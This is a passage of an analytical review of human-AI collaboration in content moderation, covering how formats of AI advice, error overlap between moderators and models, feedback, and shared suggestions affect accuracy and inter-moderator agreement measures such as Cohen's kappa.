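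If moderators also took 16% longer, they would spend about three more seconds on each post, which is more than the 1.34 seconds that tagged words saved at Snapchat. But reading arguments takes roughly the same time however long the rest of the task is, so the real delay could be much longer.

The paper's accuracy comparisons cover only the two groups with AI, and the unaided participants appear only in the analysis of written explanations. The comparisons therefore don't show whether either format made users more accurate than they would have been alone. If unaided users chose the right provision 80% of the time, for instance, two-sided arguments would have lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong and barely raised it when it was right. If unaided users were right only 50% of the time, the same arguments would have raised their accuracy a great deal in both cases.

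#### Users' written explanations

European law requires a report of illegal content to explain why the post is illegal. Two trained annotators rated the participants' explanations from 1 to 5 on coverage of the legal elements, proportionality of the reasoning, depth of the reasoning, and overall quality. None of the four ratings differed reliably between the groups. The researchers suggest that every group may have written reasonable explanations because the reporting form already asked users to mark legal elements and evidence.

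The published regression does not support the abstract's claim that a single recommendation "can degrade" users' explanations relative to unaided reporting. The unaided group's explanations scored slightly lower on each measure, by 0.05 to 0.15 points, than those of people who saw a recommendation, and none of these differences was significant. The experiment gives no evidence that either format improved or damaged what people wrote.

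The researchers also tested whether the formats encouraged excessive enforcement. When the AI recommended an overbroad provision, 91.7% of the people shown two-sided arguments chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those shown a recommendation, but the difference was not significant. Severe action is also a doubtful measure of excessive enforcement here, because the posts were illegal and removing them may have been right even when a user named the wrong law.

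### When each format is worth showing

The AI in this experiment was wrong on half the illegal posts, but a platform would use a better one. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for an AI of any accuracy *p*, then

accuracy with one recommendation = 0.867*p* + 0.460(1 − *p*)

accuracy with two-sided arguments = 0.820*p* + 0.740(1 − *p*)

The following calculation is not in the paper. The two lines cross where 0.047*p* = 0.280(1 − *p*), at *p* ≈ 0.86, so the single recommendation does better than the two-sided arguments only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Setting each line equal to *p* gives the AI accuracy above which users would do better to accept every suggestion unread, which is about 78% for the single recommendation and about 80% for the two-sided arguments.

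| AI right on | One recommendation | Arguments for and against | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 78% | 50% |
| 70% | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 86% | 81% | 81% | 86% |
| 90% | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| 95% | 85% | 82% | 95% |

On these figures, moderators given a single recommendation are never more accurate than both the AI alone and moderators given two-sided arguments. Below 80%, moderators do better with the two-sided arguments. When the single recommendation starts to work better than the arguments, the AI alone is about five points more accurate than moderators using either.

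By the same calculation, on Palod and colleagues' exam questions, one-sided reasons would do better than reasons on both sides only if the AI were right more than about 64% of the time, and accepting every answer would do better than both formats from about 62%. With only 25 people in each group, the exact thresholds mean little, but the order of the three approaches is the same.

The thresholds in the reporting experiment are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap between 86.7% and 82.0% runs from about 4 points in favour of the two-sided arguments to 13 points in favour of the recommendation. If the two-sided arguments were ahead by 4 points, they would be better however accurate the AI was, whereas if the recommendation were ahead by 13 points, it would be better once the AI was right about 68% of the time.

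The thresholds may also be quite different for professionals. Lay users given a correct recommendation still chose the wrong provision 13% of the time, perhaps because they didn't know German criminal law. If moderators who know the policy made that mistake only 3% of the time and still got 46% of cases right when the AI was wrong, they would be more accurate than the AI alone until its accuracy reached about 94%. A single recommendation would then be useful over a wide range of AI accuracy. How often trained moderators decide correctly when the AI is right (*a*) therefore matters as much as how often they catch its errors, and the reporting experiment provides little evidence about it.

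The assumption that the percentages stay fixed is also doubtful, because *b* may fall for both formats as people come to trust a reliable AI. Each participant in the experiment saw advice on two illegal posts and had little chance to learn how reliable it was. An AI is more likely to be wrong on posts that people find difficult, so *b* could be lower in a queue of hard cases than it was in the experiment.

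The researchers suggest showing two-sided arguments selectively, such as when the model's confidence is low or when the user's choice conflicts with the AI's. That would suit a platform that already lets a model decide the posts it handles well. Moderators would see arguments only on the remaining posts, where the AI is probably right less than 80% of the time and the extra seconds are more likely to help. This approach would not help with confident errors, such as the comments to which all three copies of GPT-4o in LLM-C3MOD gave the same wrong label.

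### Cues that add to an earlier judgment

Arguments for and against a verdict can repeat what the moderator already knows. *ComplLLM* describes a different format, in which a model looks for information that an earlier judgment missed and shows only that. The final reviewer sees a short description of a pattern, an excerpt and a one-sentence explanation. For the woman's comment, a useful cue would be that she is quoting someone else's insult.

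The researchers trained the model on conversations between people and a chatbot that human annotators had rated for toxicity. They took the earlier judgment from the largest demographic group of annotators in the data, Asian millennial women with at least a college degree. The reference label was the majority vote of all the annotators.

Training had three steps. A language model listed the patterns that occurred in the conversations, such as "promotes or condones violence" or "offers safe alternative". A statistical model then estimated how well each pattern, combined with the earlier judgment, predicted the reference label. Finally, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to produce the patterns that improved on the earlier judgment, and gave it no reward for patterns that did not occur in the text. In the notation of the paper's goal,

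value of the cues = best accuracy with the earlier judgment and the cues − best accuracy with the earlier judgment alone

"Best accuracy" is the score of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination goes with a toxic label. The earlier judgment was right 84.7% of the time, and adding the cues raised the best accuracy to 87.8%.

The researchers then showed the cues to 232 crowd workers in the United States, who earned $3 plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each worker judged seven conversations in each of four conditions.

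| What participants saw besides the conversation | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
| Cues chosen without regard to the earlier judgment | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Cues chosen to add to the earlier judgment | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |
| A bare "toxic" or "not toxic" prediction | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |

Cues chosen to add information raised accuracy by 11 points, while a bare prediction did not raise it. Cues chosen without regard to the earlier judgment did not help either, so short cues aren't always better than a prediction. These cues included features such as insults and profanity, which a reader can easily see without help.

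#### A puzzle in the accuracy scores

Accuracy near 50% on a yes-or-no question is what random guessing would produce. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which reports that participants in every condition saw the earlier judgment. If that judgment was right 84.7% of the time, a participant who copied it would have beaten every group in the table by more than 20 points. To score 49.8%, participants would have had to reject at least 41% of the right judgments.

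The paper's descriptions of the procedure don't resolve this, because they seem to conflict. According to the main text, the researchers divided 28 conversations into four sets of seven and assigned each set to a condition at random. According to the appendix, the software drew seven conversations at random from the dataset for each block and each participant, and the no-cue group saw the earlier judgment. But the published screenshot of that group's screen appears to show only the conversation and the questions.

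Participants may never have seen the earlier judgment, which would explain the no-cue group's poor score but not the results with bare predictions. The no-cue group would then have been unaided, and its score would reflect how hard the conversations were. In the example on the screenshot, a chatbot is asked how it can recognise neo-Nazis and Muslims in the street and answers "By their looks and their behavior". Reasonable people could disagree about whether that reply is toxic. The bare predictions, however, came from a model that was about as accurate as the earlier judgment combined with the cues, so people who mostly followed it should have scored well above 50%.

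The conversations may also have been harder than a random sample, perhaps because the researchers favoured ones that the earlier judgment had got wrong. The appendix does describe the cues as a way to help participants "catch labeling errors". If the researchers did favour such conversations, the 60.9% would estimate *b*, the share of wrong suggestions that people correct, but would not show whether the cues lead people to overturn right ones.

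The four conditions can still be compared, because every participant worked under all of them in varying order. The cues probably made people more accurate on these conversations. But we can't use the experiment to predict team accuracy in a real queue, because that depends on how often the earlier judgment was right on the conversations people saw.

The cues helped some people dramatically and others hardly at all. The researchers tested no deliberately misleading cues, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a wrong one. Many cues hint at a verdict. Few people who read that a reply "promotes violence" would expect the answer to be "not toxic", so a wrong cue of this kind could mislead a moderator in the same way as a wrong rationale.

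A platform could train such a model on its own reviewers' mistakes, using decisions that senior staff later corrected. The cues would then draw attention to what reviewers most often miss, such as quotation or local slang. Qwen3-8B is small enough for most companies to run, but the method depends on reliable corrections from people who had not seen another model's verdict.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

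The platform can also change when moderators see the suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI advice. Cognitive forcing means adding a step that interrupts quick acceptance, such as asking people to decide before they see the advice. A moderator who has already worked out that the woman is quoting an insult has a reason to reject the label "hate speech".

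Users of software that marks arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings describe something similar in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025). The researchers asked whether they would rather see the AI's marks from the start or score the recording by hand and then use the AI as a check. One person commented that "one actually gets influenced and questions one's decisions again". Another had gone back over a decision because the AI marked no arousal, so the absence of a mark can also influence a user. These are individual remarks and don't show which order produced better scores.

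Having moderators decide before they see the model's suggestion can raise or lower accuracy, because people who have committed to an answer resist both good and bad advice. It is therefore more likely to help with a queue of hard posts, where the model is often wrong, than with an ordinary queue.

Having moderators decide before they see the suggestion also removes most of the time that advice could save. They have to read the whole post unaided, so highlighted words can't speed up the reading. At 18 seconds a post, 1,000 posts take five hours. If reading the suggestion and reconsidering took another five seconds each time, the same posts would take about 6.4 hours. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* notes, citing earlier research, that more deliberative designs often take more effort and are harder to use.

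A platform could reduce the extra time by showing the suggestion only when it conflicts with the moderator's decision, much as Google's rater validation brings in more raters after a confident disagreement. In the invented queue, the model is right on 900 posts and the unaided moderators on 850. Suppose the moderators are right on 70 of the 100 posts the model gets wrong. With yes-or-no verdicts, they would then disagree with the model on 190 posts. Reconsidering those for another 18 seconds each would take 57 minutes, about a fifth of the original five hours.

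The model is right on 120 of those 190 posts. Moderators who always deferred to it would make 900 correct decisions, the same as the model, so they must settle more than 63% of the disagreements correctly to do better. If they settled 75% correctly, they would make about 922 correct decisions. Even if they settled all of them correctly, 30 posts would remain wrong, because the moderators and the model made the same mistake and no disagreement prompted a second look. If the moderators were right on only 20 of the posts the model gets wrong, 80 mistakes would go through this way.

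## Whether people and models go wrong on different posts

In the last example, 30 posts were still misclassified because the moderators and the model had made the same mistake. Showing the suggestion differently would probably not correct many of these errors. A person and a model can do better together than the better of the two alone only if they make at least some of their errors on different posts. Whoever makes the final decision also needs some way to tell whose answer to take when the two differ.

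### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

Suppose moderators and a model separately judge the same 1,000 posts, and each gets 900 right. Together, they could at best get right every post that at least one of them judged correctly. We call this the ceiling, and the more their errors overlap, the lower it is.

| Where the errors fall | Both right | One right | Neither right | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
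| On the same posts | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| Independently | 810 | 180 | 10 | 99% |
| Never on the same post | 800 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

Errors are independent if the moderator is equally likely to be wrong on a post whether or not the model is wrong on it. If the model and the moderator are each wrong on 10% of posts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of posts, or ten in a thousand.

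For yes-or-no verdicts, a platform can work out the ceiling from three numbers. Let *h* now be the unaided moderators' accuracy on the whole queue, *p* the model's accuracy, and *d* the share of posts on which their verdicts differ. Then

ceiling = (*h* + *p* + *d*) / 2

If a person and a model are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of posts, and the ceiling on their combined accuracy is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.99. If the two accuracies stay the same, more disagreement raises the ceiling, because one of the two must be right whenever they disagree.

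With independent errors, a team reaches the ceiling of 990 correct posts only by settling all 180 disagreements correctly. The moderators are right on half of them. If the team settled each one by tossing a coin, it would get 810 + 90 = 900 posts right, no more than the moderators or the model would alone. Settling three quarters of them correctly would bring the total to 945.

Assuming that moderators' and models' errors are fully independent is optimistic, because some posts are hard for everyone. Suppose the moderators and the model are each right on 97% of 800 ordinary posts and 62% of 200 hard ones, or 90% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will be wrong on about 30 posts instead of ten, and the ceiling drops from 99% to 97%. The Korean experiment described earlier suggests that people and models find some of the same comments hard, since the copies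 of GPT-4o were most often wrong where the human annotators had also disagreed.

Moderators and models are more likely to make different errors when they have different information. A moderator who can open the conversation sees that a woman is quoting a slur someone shouted at her, while a model that receives only her comment has much less evidence of this. The model may recognise a coded number or a foreign insult that the moderator has never seen.

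### Google's 400 disagreements

Thomas and colleagues at Google checked who was right when a model and trained moderators disagreed. The larger version of PaLM 2 gave 80,000 verdicts under four policies and disagreed with the moderators on 5,896 of them. The researchers took 100 of these disagreements from each policy. Two researchers labelled each comment separately, and a third helped settle any differences.

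| Policy | Model right | Raters right | Too little context to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49 | 43 | 8 |
| Harassment | 43 | 47 | 10 |
| Election misinformation | 43 | 52 | 5 |
| Violent extremism | 34 | 50 | 16 |

With only 100 comments per policy, most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The widest, for violent extremism, would arise about 8% of the time if the raters and the model were equally likely to be right. A cautious reading is that each was right in roughly half of the disagreements. Combining their judgments could therefore improve accuracy a lot, but neither is a safe default when they disagree.

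For hate speech, the raters and the model disagreed on 8.9% of comments. If the researchers' judgments were correct, settling every disagreement correctly would fix the raters' mistakes on about 4.4% of all comments and the model's on about 3.8%. Half the comments in the test set broke a rule, so these shares would be different in a live queue, where most posts are harmless.

Some errors were predictable. On elections, the model tended to flag any misinformation, including claims about COVID-19 that the policy did not cover. On extremism, the policy called for caution about any mention of a terrorist group, while the model seemed to weigh the context. A moderator could learn tendencies like these and use them to decide when to overrule the model. Other errors were harder to anticipate. The model caught a comment with the number 88, a Nazi reference that a rater had apparently missed, but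 it missed what was probably a disguised slur in another comment.

Thomas and colleagues caution that the researchers who judged the disagreements were not policy experts. Like the model, the researchers saw each comment without the page around it, while the raters had seen the page. When the right label depended on the page, the researchers may have sided with the model because they lacked the same information, so the check may overstate the model's accuracy. The model and most of the comments date from 2023, and a current model would presumably make fewer of these errors.

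The check also can't establish the ceiling on combined accuracy, because the researchers sampled only disagreements and so would have missed any rule-breaking comment that both the raters and the model passed. No one tested whether the raters themselves could have settled the disagreements.

### How far doctors' errors overlapped with a system's

We can measure the overlap in the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, because the doctors answered both before and after seeing the system's advice. We calculated the last two columns of this table from the published counts.

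| Task | Doctors alone | System alone | Doctors with advice | Ceiling | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% | 69% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% | 58% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 56% |
| Risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% | 52% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 49% |
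| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% | 55% |

Doctors with advice fell well short of the ceiling in every set and came within ten points of it in only three. The doctors who read X-rays settled most disagreements correctly, but their set was the smallest, with 288 decisions.

Only the first two sets used real AI tools, so the overlap in the other five, which used simulated systems, is weak evidence of how real tools err. On the colorectal clips, the doctors and the tool were wrong together 13% of the time, about twice the 6% expected if their errors were independent. On the X-rays, the overlap was about what chance would produce.

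The ceiling assumes that doctors never change an answer they share with the system, which is not quite true. When they viewed the colorectal clips a second time, doctors corrected 245 shared wrong answers and changed 173 shared right answers to wrong ones.

In the bottom four rows, the system was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors with advice did worse than the system alone, mainly because they trusted themselves too much. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, doctors in these four sets kept a wrong answer 59% to 84% of the time when the system was right, but gave up a right answer only 9% to 15% of the time when the system was wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the result a "dominance trap" and suggest a different cause, that a strong system discourages people from correcting it.

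They had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which makes people resist it. A moderator who sees the model's verdict from the start could easily rely on it too much.

### Results from many experiments

The broadest evidence on whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, mentioned at the start. It covers 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone by 0.64.

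The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The type of task mattered too. When people chose among fixed options, as moderators do when they judge a post, the combination lost 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it gained 0.19, but that gain rested on only 34 comparisons and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

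Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with two tasks that other researchers ran using the same interface and participant pool and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Rough arithmetic supports this, assuming that the errors were independent and that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with. The people judging hotel reviews settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but needed 69% to match the AI's accuracy. The people identifying birds settled about 86% correctly and needed 61% to match their own unaided score.

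Some moderators on a team may be more accurate than the model while others are less accurate. At Snapchat, the best unaided moderator was slightly more accurate than the simulated model, and the weakest was much less accurate. The same way of showing suggestions might therefore suit one of them and not the other.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall disappeared when Vaccaro and her colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems or better designs were closing the gap. The same group's 2026 analysis of generative AI makes that less likely. It found a shortfall of 0.35 across 54 experiments, or 0.20 with eight outliers left out.

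The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the studies differed in many other ways and the analysis did not correct for testing many factors. In the 2024 data, only three experiments had set the division of work in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Splitting a task into parts is also different from dividing posts between people and a model.

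### When the person and the AI are equally good

In many experiments, the AI was so much better than the participants that combining the two had little chance of beating the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies in which an AI's explanations had appeared to help people. People assisted by the AI did not beat the AI working alone in any of those studies.

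They therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, not all of whom passed the screening, for three tasks. In two of the tasks, workers judged whether each of 50 reviews, of beers in one and books in the other, was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

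People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. People who also saw an explanation scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out.

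Bansal and colleagues found that, for the beer reviews and the law questions, the AI was right on many items that unaided people found hard, and people found some of the AI's mistakes easy to correct. For the book reviews, the AI was right on few of the items people struggled with. The relative gain over unaided people was also smallest there, at 2.2% compared with 20.1% on the law questions, as one would expect if a team's gain depends on its members making different mistakes.

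Several features of the experiment made it easier for people to benefit than it would be in moderation. The researchers chose unambiguous reviews. After every item, participants learned whether they had been right, whereas a moderator may learn of a mistake only much later, if at all. Participants who simply copied the AI also could not earn the bonus for scoring above 90%.

### Learning when to trust the model

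That last difference may explain part of the poor average result. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included a condition in which participants received the correct answer after each case. A typical study had people judge about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, which gave them little chance to learn which kinds of case the AI got wrong.

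| Condition | Gain over the better of the two alone (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Only the last result is clearly different from zero. The figure for explanations with feedback is based on 24 comparisons, and no study varied feedback by itself, so the experiments that provided feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues say that controlled experiments are needed to establish whether the relationship is causal.

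Their explanation is still plausible for moderation. A moderator who reads that the model flagged a comment for containing a slur can't tell from that alone whether such reasons are reliable. If senior reviewers' corrections arrive the same day, she can learn that the model often misjudges people who quote abuse. Platforms already audit a sample of decisions, so they could test this by promptly sending the results to a random half of their moderators.

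### What happens as models improve

A stronger model leaves fewer errors for people to fix. In this invented example, moderators are right on 900 of 1,000 posts, their errors are independent of the model's, and only the model improves.

| Model right on | Disagreements | Moderators right in | Share to settle correctly to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 950 | 140 | 45 | 68% |
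| 980 | 116 | 18 | 84% |
| 990 | 108 | 9 | 92% |

Disagreements fall by less than half, because moderators still make their own mistakes, but the number in which the moderator is right falls from 90 to nine. Moderators who disagree with the best of these models are wrong eleven times out of twelve, so deferring to it is usually sensible, even though they then miss nine of its errors that they could have corrected.

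These errors would also be rare. The best model would err on about one post in a hundred, which at 18 seconds a post is one error every half hour. To correct it, a moderator would have to stay alert throughout and be confident enough to overrule a system that was right on the other 99 posts.

As models improve, it becomes harder to believe that their errors are independent of people's. The mistakes that remain after several generations of improvement are likely to be on difficult posts, which people also misjudge. Bansal and colleagues note that when an AI is much more accurate than people, people's errors are more likely to include all of the AI's. If moderators were right on only 60% of the best model's ten remaining mistakes, they could fix at most six.

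However, a model that is right on 99% of all posts might be right on 99.8% of ordinary ones and only 60% of a rare kind, such as jokes in a regional dialect. A moderator who speaks the dialect and disagrees with the model about such a joke may well be right. So people can still be useful alongside a very strong model, provided the platform knows which kinds of posts the model is weak on.

### Which posts people still judge better

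Recent comparisons give only a partial answer. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), from Zefr, a company that sells brand-safety services, compared professional reviewers with multimodal models, which process images and video as well as text. Both classified content for advertisers who do not want their ads beside harmful material. The reviewers' overall F1 score was 0.98, higher than any model's, and the models were weakest where the decision depended on context.

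This seems to contradict Meta's claim that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but the two companies tested different content, models and reviewers. The models Zefr tested are also now more than a year old. With reviewers already scoring 0.98, advice could hardly make them more accurate in a queue like Zefr's, but could mainly save time.

Moderating hate speech in many languages still seems to require people. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested widely used classifiers and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced. In every language, full automation would either have removed a large amount of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. The classifiers were better at ranking tweets, and usually placed hateful ones near the top.

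The researchers then simulated moderators reviewing tweets in the order of such a ranking, which also accounted for how much attention each tweet received in its first ten minutes. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German, while a comparable effect in Arabic required at least ten times as many. The simulation estimates how many moderators would be needed, but it does not show that they correctly judge the tweets a model gets wrong.

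A model's confidence could help decide whether to use its answer or the human moderator's. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models used as moderators, found that every model it tested was overconfident. Sending people the half of the items that a model was least confident about still reduced its error rate on the rest, but by much more for some models than for others.

Two of the models erred in opposite directions, one mainly by flagging harmless posts and the other by missing harmful ones. Moderators should question the first model's flags and look for harmful posts that the second let through. If the platform replaced one model with the other, moderators who kept their old habits would look for the old model's errors instead of the new one's.

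A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no figures on how often professional moderators and a current model are wrong about the same posts. A platform could get these figures from its own queue by measuring the three numbers in the ceiling formula for each policy and language. It would have to record the moderators' verdicts before showing them the model's.

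## Whether more agreement among moderators means better decisions

Consistency is valuable in itself. If two people post the same joke and a platform removes only one of the posts, one of the two decisions is unfair. Platforms and researchers therefore often list consistency, along with speed and accuracy, among the gains they expect from assisted review. Two moderators who see the same suggestion will usually agree more often than two who see none. But they may agree on a wrong decision, and the usual measures of agreement don't distinguish that from agreeing on a right one.

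### Two measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of posts on which two people give the same verdict. It can mislead in a queue where few posts break a rule, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree on most posts even if they barely read them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes how often each person removes posts, works out how often the two would agree if they handed out those removals at random, and measures how far they do better:

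kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two moderators both judge 100 posts from a queue where about half the posts break a rule, and then 100 from a queue where few do.

| | Half the posts break a rule | Few posts break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 45 | 5 |
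| Both approve | 45 | 85 |
| Only the first removes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second removes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second queue, each moderator removes 10 posts in 100. Two people who each removed a tenth of the posts at random would both remove 1% and both approve 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. For more than two people, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

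Percent agreement can rise without any rise in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators read the same policy document and judged whether AI customer-service agents had complied with it. They agreed on 65.0% of conversations at first and 74.2% later, but kappa stayed at 0.306. Both had become more likely to answer "compliant", which by the published figures raised chance agreement from about 50% to 63%. The annotators had agreed much more on whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly (84.2%, with a kappa of 0.686), but judging compliance with a written policy is closer to what moderators do.

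### What a shared suggestion does to both measures

Kappa corrects for the agreement that comes from two moderators both approving most posts, but not for the agreement that comes from both reading the same advice.

The invented queue of 1,000 posts, 200 of them violating, illustrates how much this matters. Unaided moderators correctly judge 85% of both violating and non-violating posts, and they err independently of one another. As in an earlier example, moderators who see the model's suggestions keep 97% of its correct verdicts and fix 20% of its wrong ones. Two such moderators would agree as follows.

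| What both moderators see | Accuracy of each | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 85% | 75% | 0.38 |
| Suggestions from a model that is right on 90% | 89% | 92% | 0.78 |
| Suggestions from a model that is right on 70% | 74% | 86% | 0.70 |

With the weaker model, each moderator becomes 11 points less accurate while kappa nearly doubles. Real moderators would probably start to distrust a model that was wrong three times in ten, so the effect in the last row is exaggerated. But if moderators accepted every suggestion, kappa would be 1 however bad the model was. If a platform audited its moderators by having a second assisted reviewer repeat some decisions, it would see fewer disagreements in both assisted rows and could take that for an improvement.

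Even a vote that requires four of five people to agree can let most of a model's suggestions through. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment on labelling community conversations, at least four of the five annotators chose 24% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen them, and 56% to 65% when they had. Schroeder and colleagues argue that researchers who cite high agreement after such assistance need to be confident that the model's reading of the labels is more correct than people's own, which is hard to establish when the labels are subjective.

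### Model explanations and the sentiment of tweets

*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) compared agreement among people who had and had not read a model's explanations, on a task other than moderation. Twenty participants, nearly all graduate students, each wrote instructions telling GPT-4o how to rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. They looked over the model's ratings, revised their instructions and ran them again, at least four times, with no correct answers to check against. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive 10 or 50 tweets a round, with or without access to the model's explanations. At the end, everyone rated the same 50 tweets by hand.

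Accuracy in this study means the share of those 50 tweets that GPT-4o, following a participant's instructions, rated the same way the participant did by hand.

| | Saw explanations (8 people) | Saw none (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average kappa between participants' own ratings | 0.333 | 0.193 |
| Accuracy of their first instructions | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy of their last instructions | 56.3% | 53.5% |
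| People whose accuracy improved | 2 | 7 |

People who read the explanations agreed more with one another, but their accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose among participants without explanations, and only this upward trend was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Those participants also rewrote their rules more between rounds. He and colleagues conclude that the explanations led people to align with the model, when the exercise was meant to align the model with them.

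The group with explanations started eight points ahead, which He and colleagues attributed to chance because participants wrote their first instructions before reading any explanation. But the hand ratings used as the reference came last, after several rounds of reading explanations. If the explanations had moved participants' judgment closer to GPT-4o's, even their first instructions would have scored higher against those ratings. This lead may therefore be another sign of the model's influence, though in groups this small it could also be chance.

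The comparison is weaker than a randomised one. He and colleagues assigned ten people to each group, but one person switched the explanations off after the first round and another never used them, so both were counted in the group without explanations. People who prefer no explanations may also rate tweets more idiosyncratically. The study also can't show whether the more uniform ratings were better. The tweets came with labels from the original dataset, but participants' ratings matched those labels even less than they matched one another's (an average kappa of 0.114).

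### Disputes between customers and businesses

Moderators can agree more and still be biased in the same direction. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moderators favour the stronger party in a dispute, and whether advice changes that. It used 100 real disputes from Dianping, a Chinese site for reviews of restaurants, hotels and other local services, where customers can complain and businesses can reply. Ordinary users vote on which side is more reasonable, and they had sided with the customer in half of these disputes and with the business in the other half.

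They then altered each dispute by adding one of ten cues associated with power, such as citing a platform rule or threatening a penalty. For nine of the ten, they made one version with the cue in the customer's review and another with it in the business's reply. The tenth reversed the order in which the two sides spoke.

Fifty people took part, mostly experienced users of such sites, with an average age of 26. Each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the business to strong support for the customer. Half of them also saw a suggestion that the researchers attributed to AI but had assembled from the crowd's verdict and the best reasons that crowd moderators had given. The suggested verdict was the same for the original and altered versions of a dispute, so the added cue did not affect the advice.

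The table gives the size, in standard deviations, of the shift toward the business when the researchers added a cue. It leaves out four cues that had no significant effect in either group.

| Cue added to one side's statement | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Citing a platform rule | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| An empty link to an outside source | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 |
| Threatening a penalty | 0.46 | 0.21 |
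| Offering or demanding compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Extra, irrelevant text | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Without advice, five of the ten cues significantly shifted judgments toward the business. In the published results, advice shrank three of these biases, two of them only slightly. The bias from technical language was no longer significant, the bias from citing rules grew, and a new bias appeared for empty links, so the total was still five. The paper lists four biases as alleviated, one as eliminated and one as amplified, which adds up to six because it counts the bias from technical language twice.

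Participants often read the same words differently depending on who wrote them. They took a business's offer of compensation as a sign of responsibility and a customer's request for a discount as opportunism. One said a customer's threat was "more like emotional expressions" while a business's was normal or official.

Even the corrected count makes the effect of advice look clearer than it was, because a cue can be significant in one group but not the other without the groups differing much. When Li and colleagues compared the two groups' ratings of the altered disputes directly, only the disputes with threats differed significantly (p = 0.014). The p-values for the bias that grew and the one that appeared were 0.60 and 0.92. With ten kinds of alteration to test, the one significant result could be chance.

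The new bias is an example. Multiplying each effect size by its standard deviation gives the average shift in rating points. An empty link moved ratings toward the business by about 0.26 points without advice and 0.30 with it. The standard deviation of the shifts fell from 1.35 to 0.97, so a shift of similar size became easier to detect. The standard deviation was also smaller with advice for the other nine cues. The advice seems to have made people's responses more uniform without much changing their average lean toward the business when there was an empty link.

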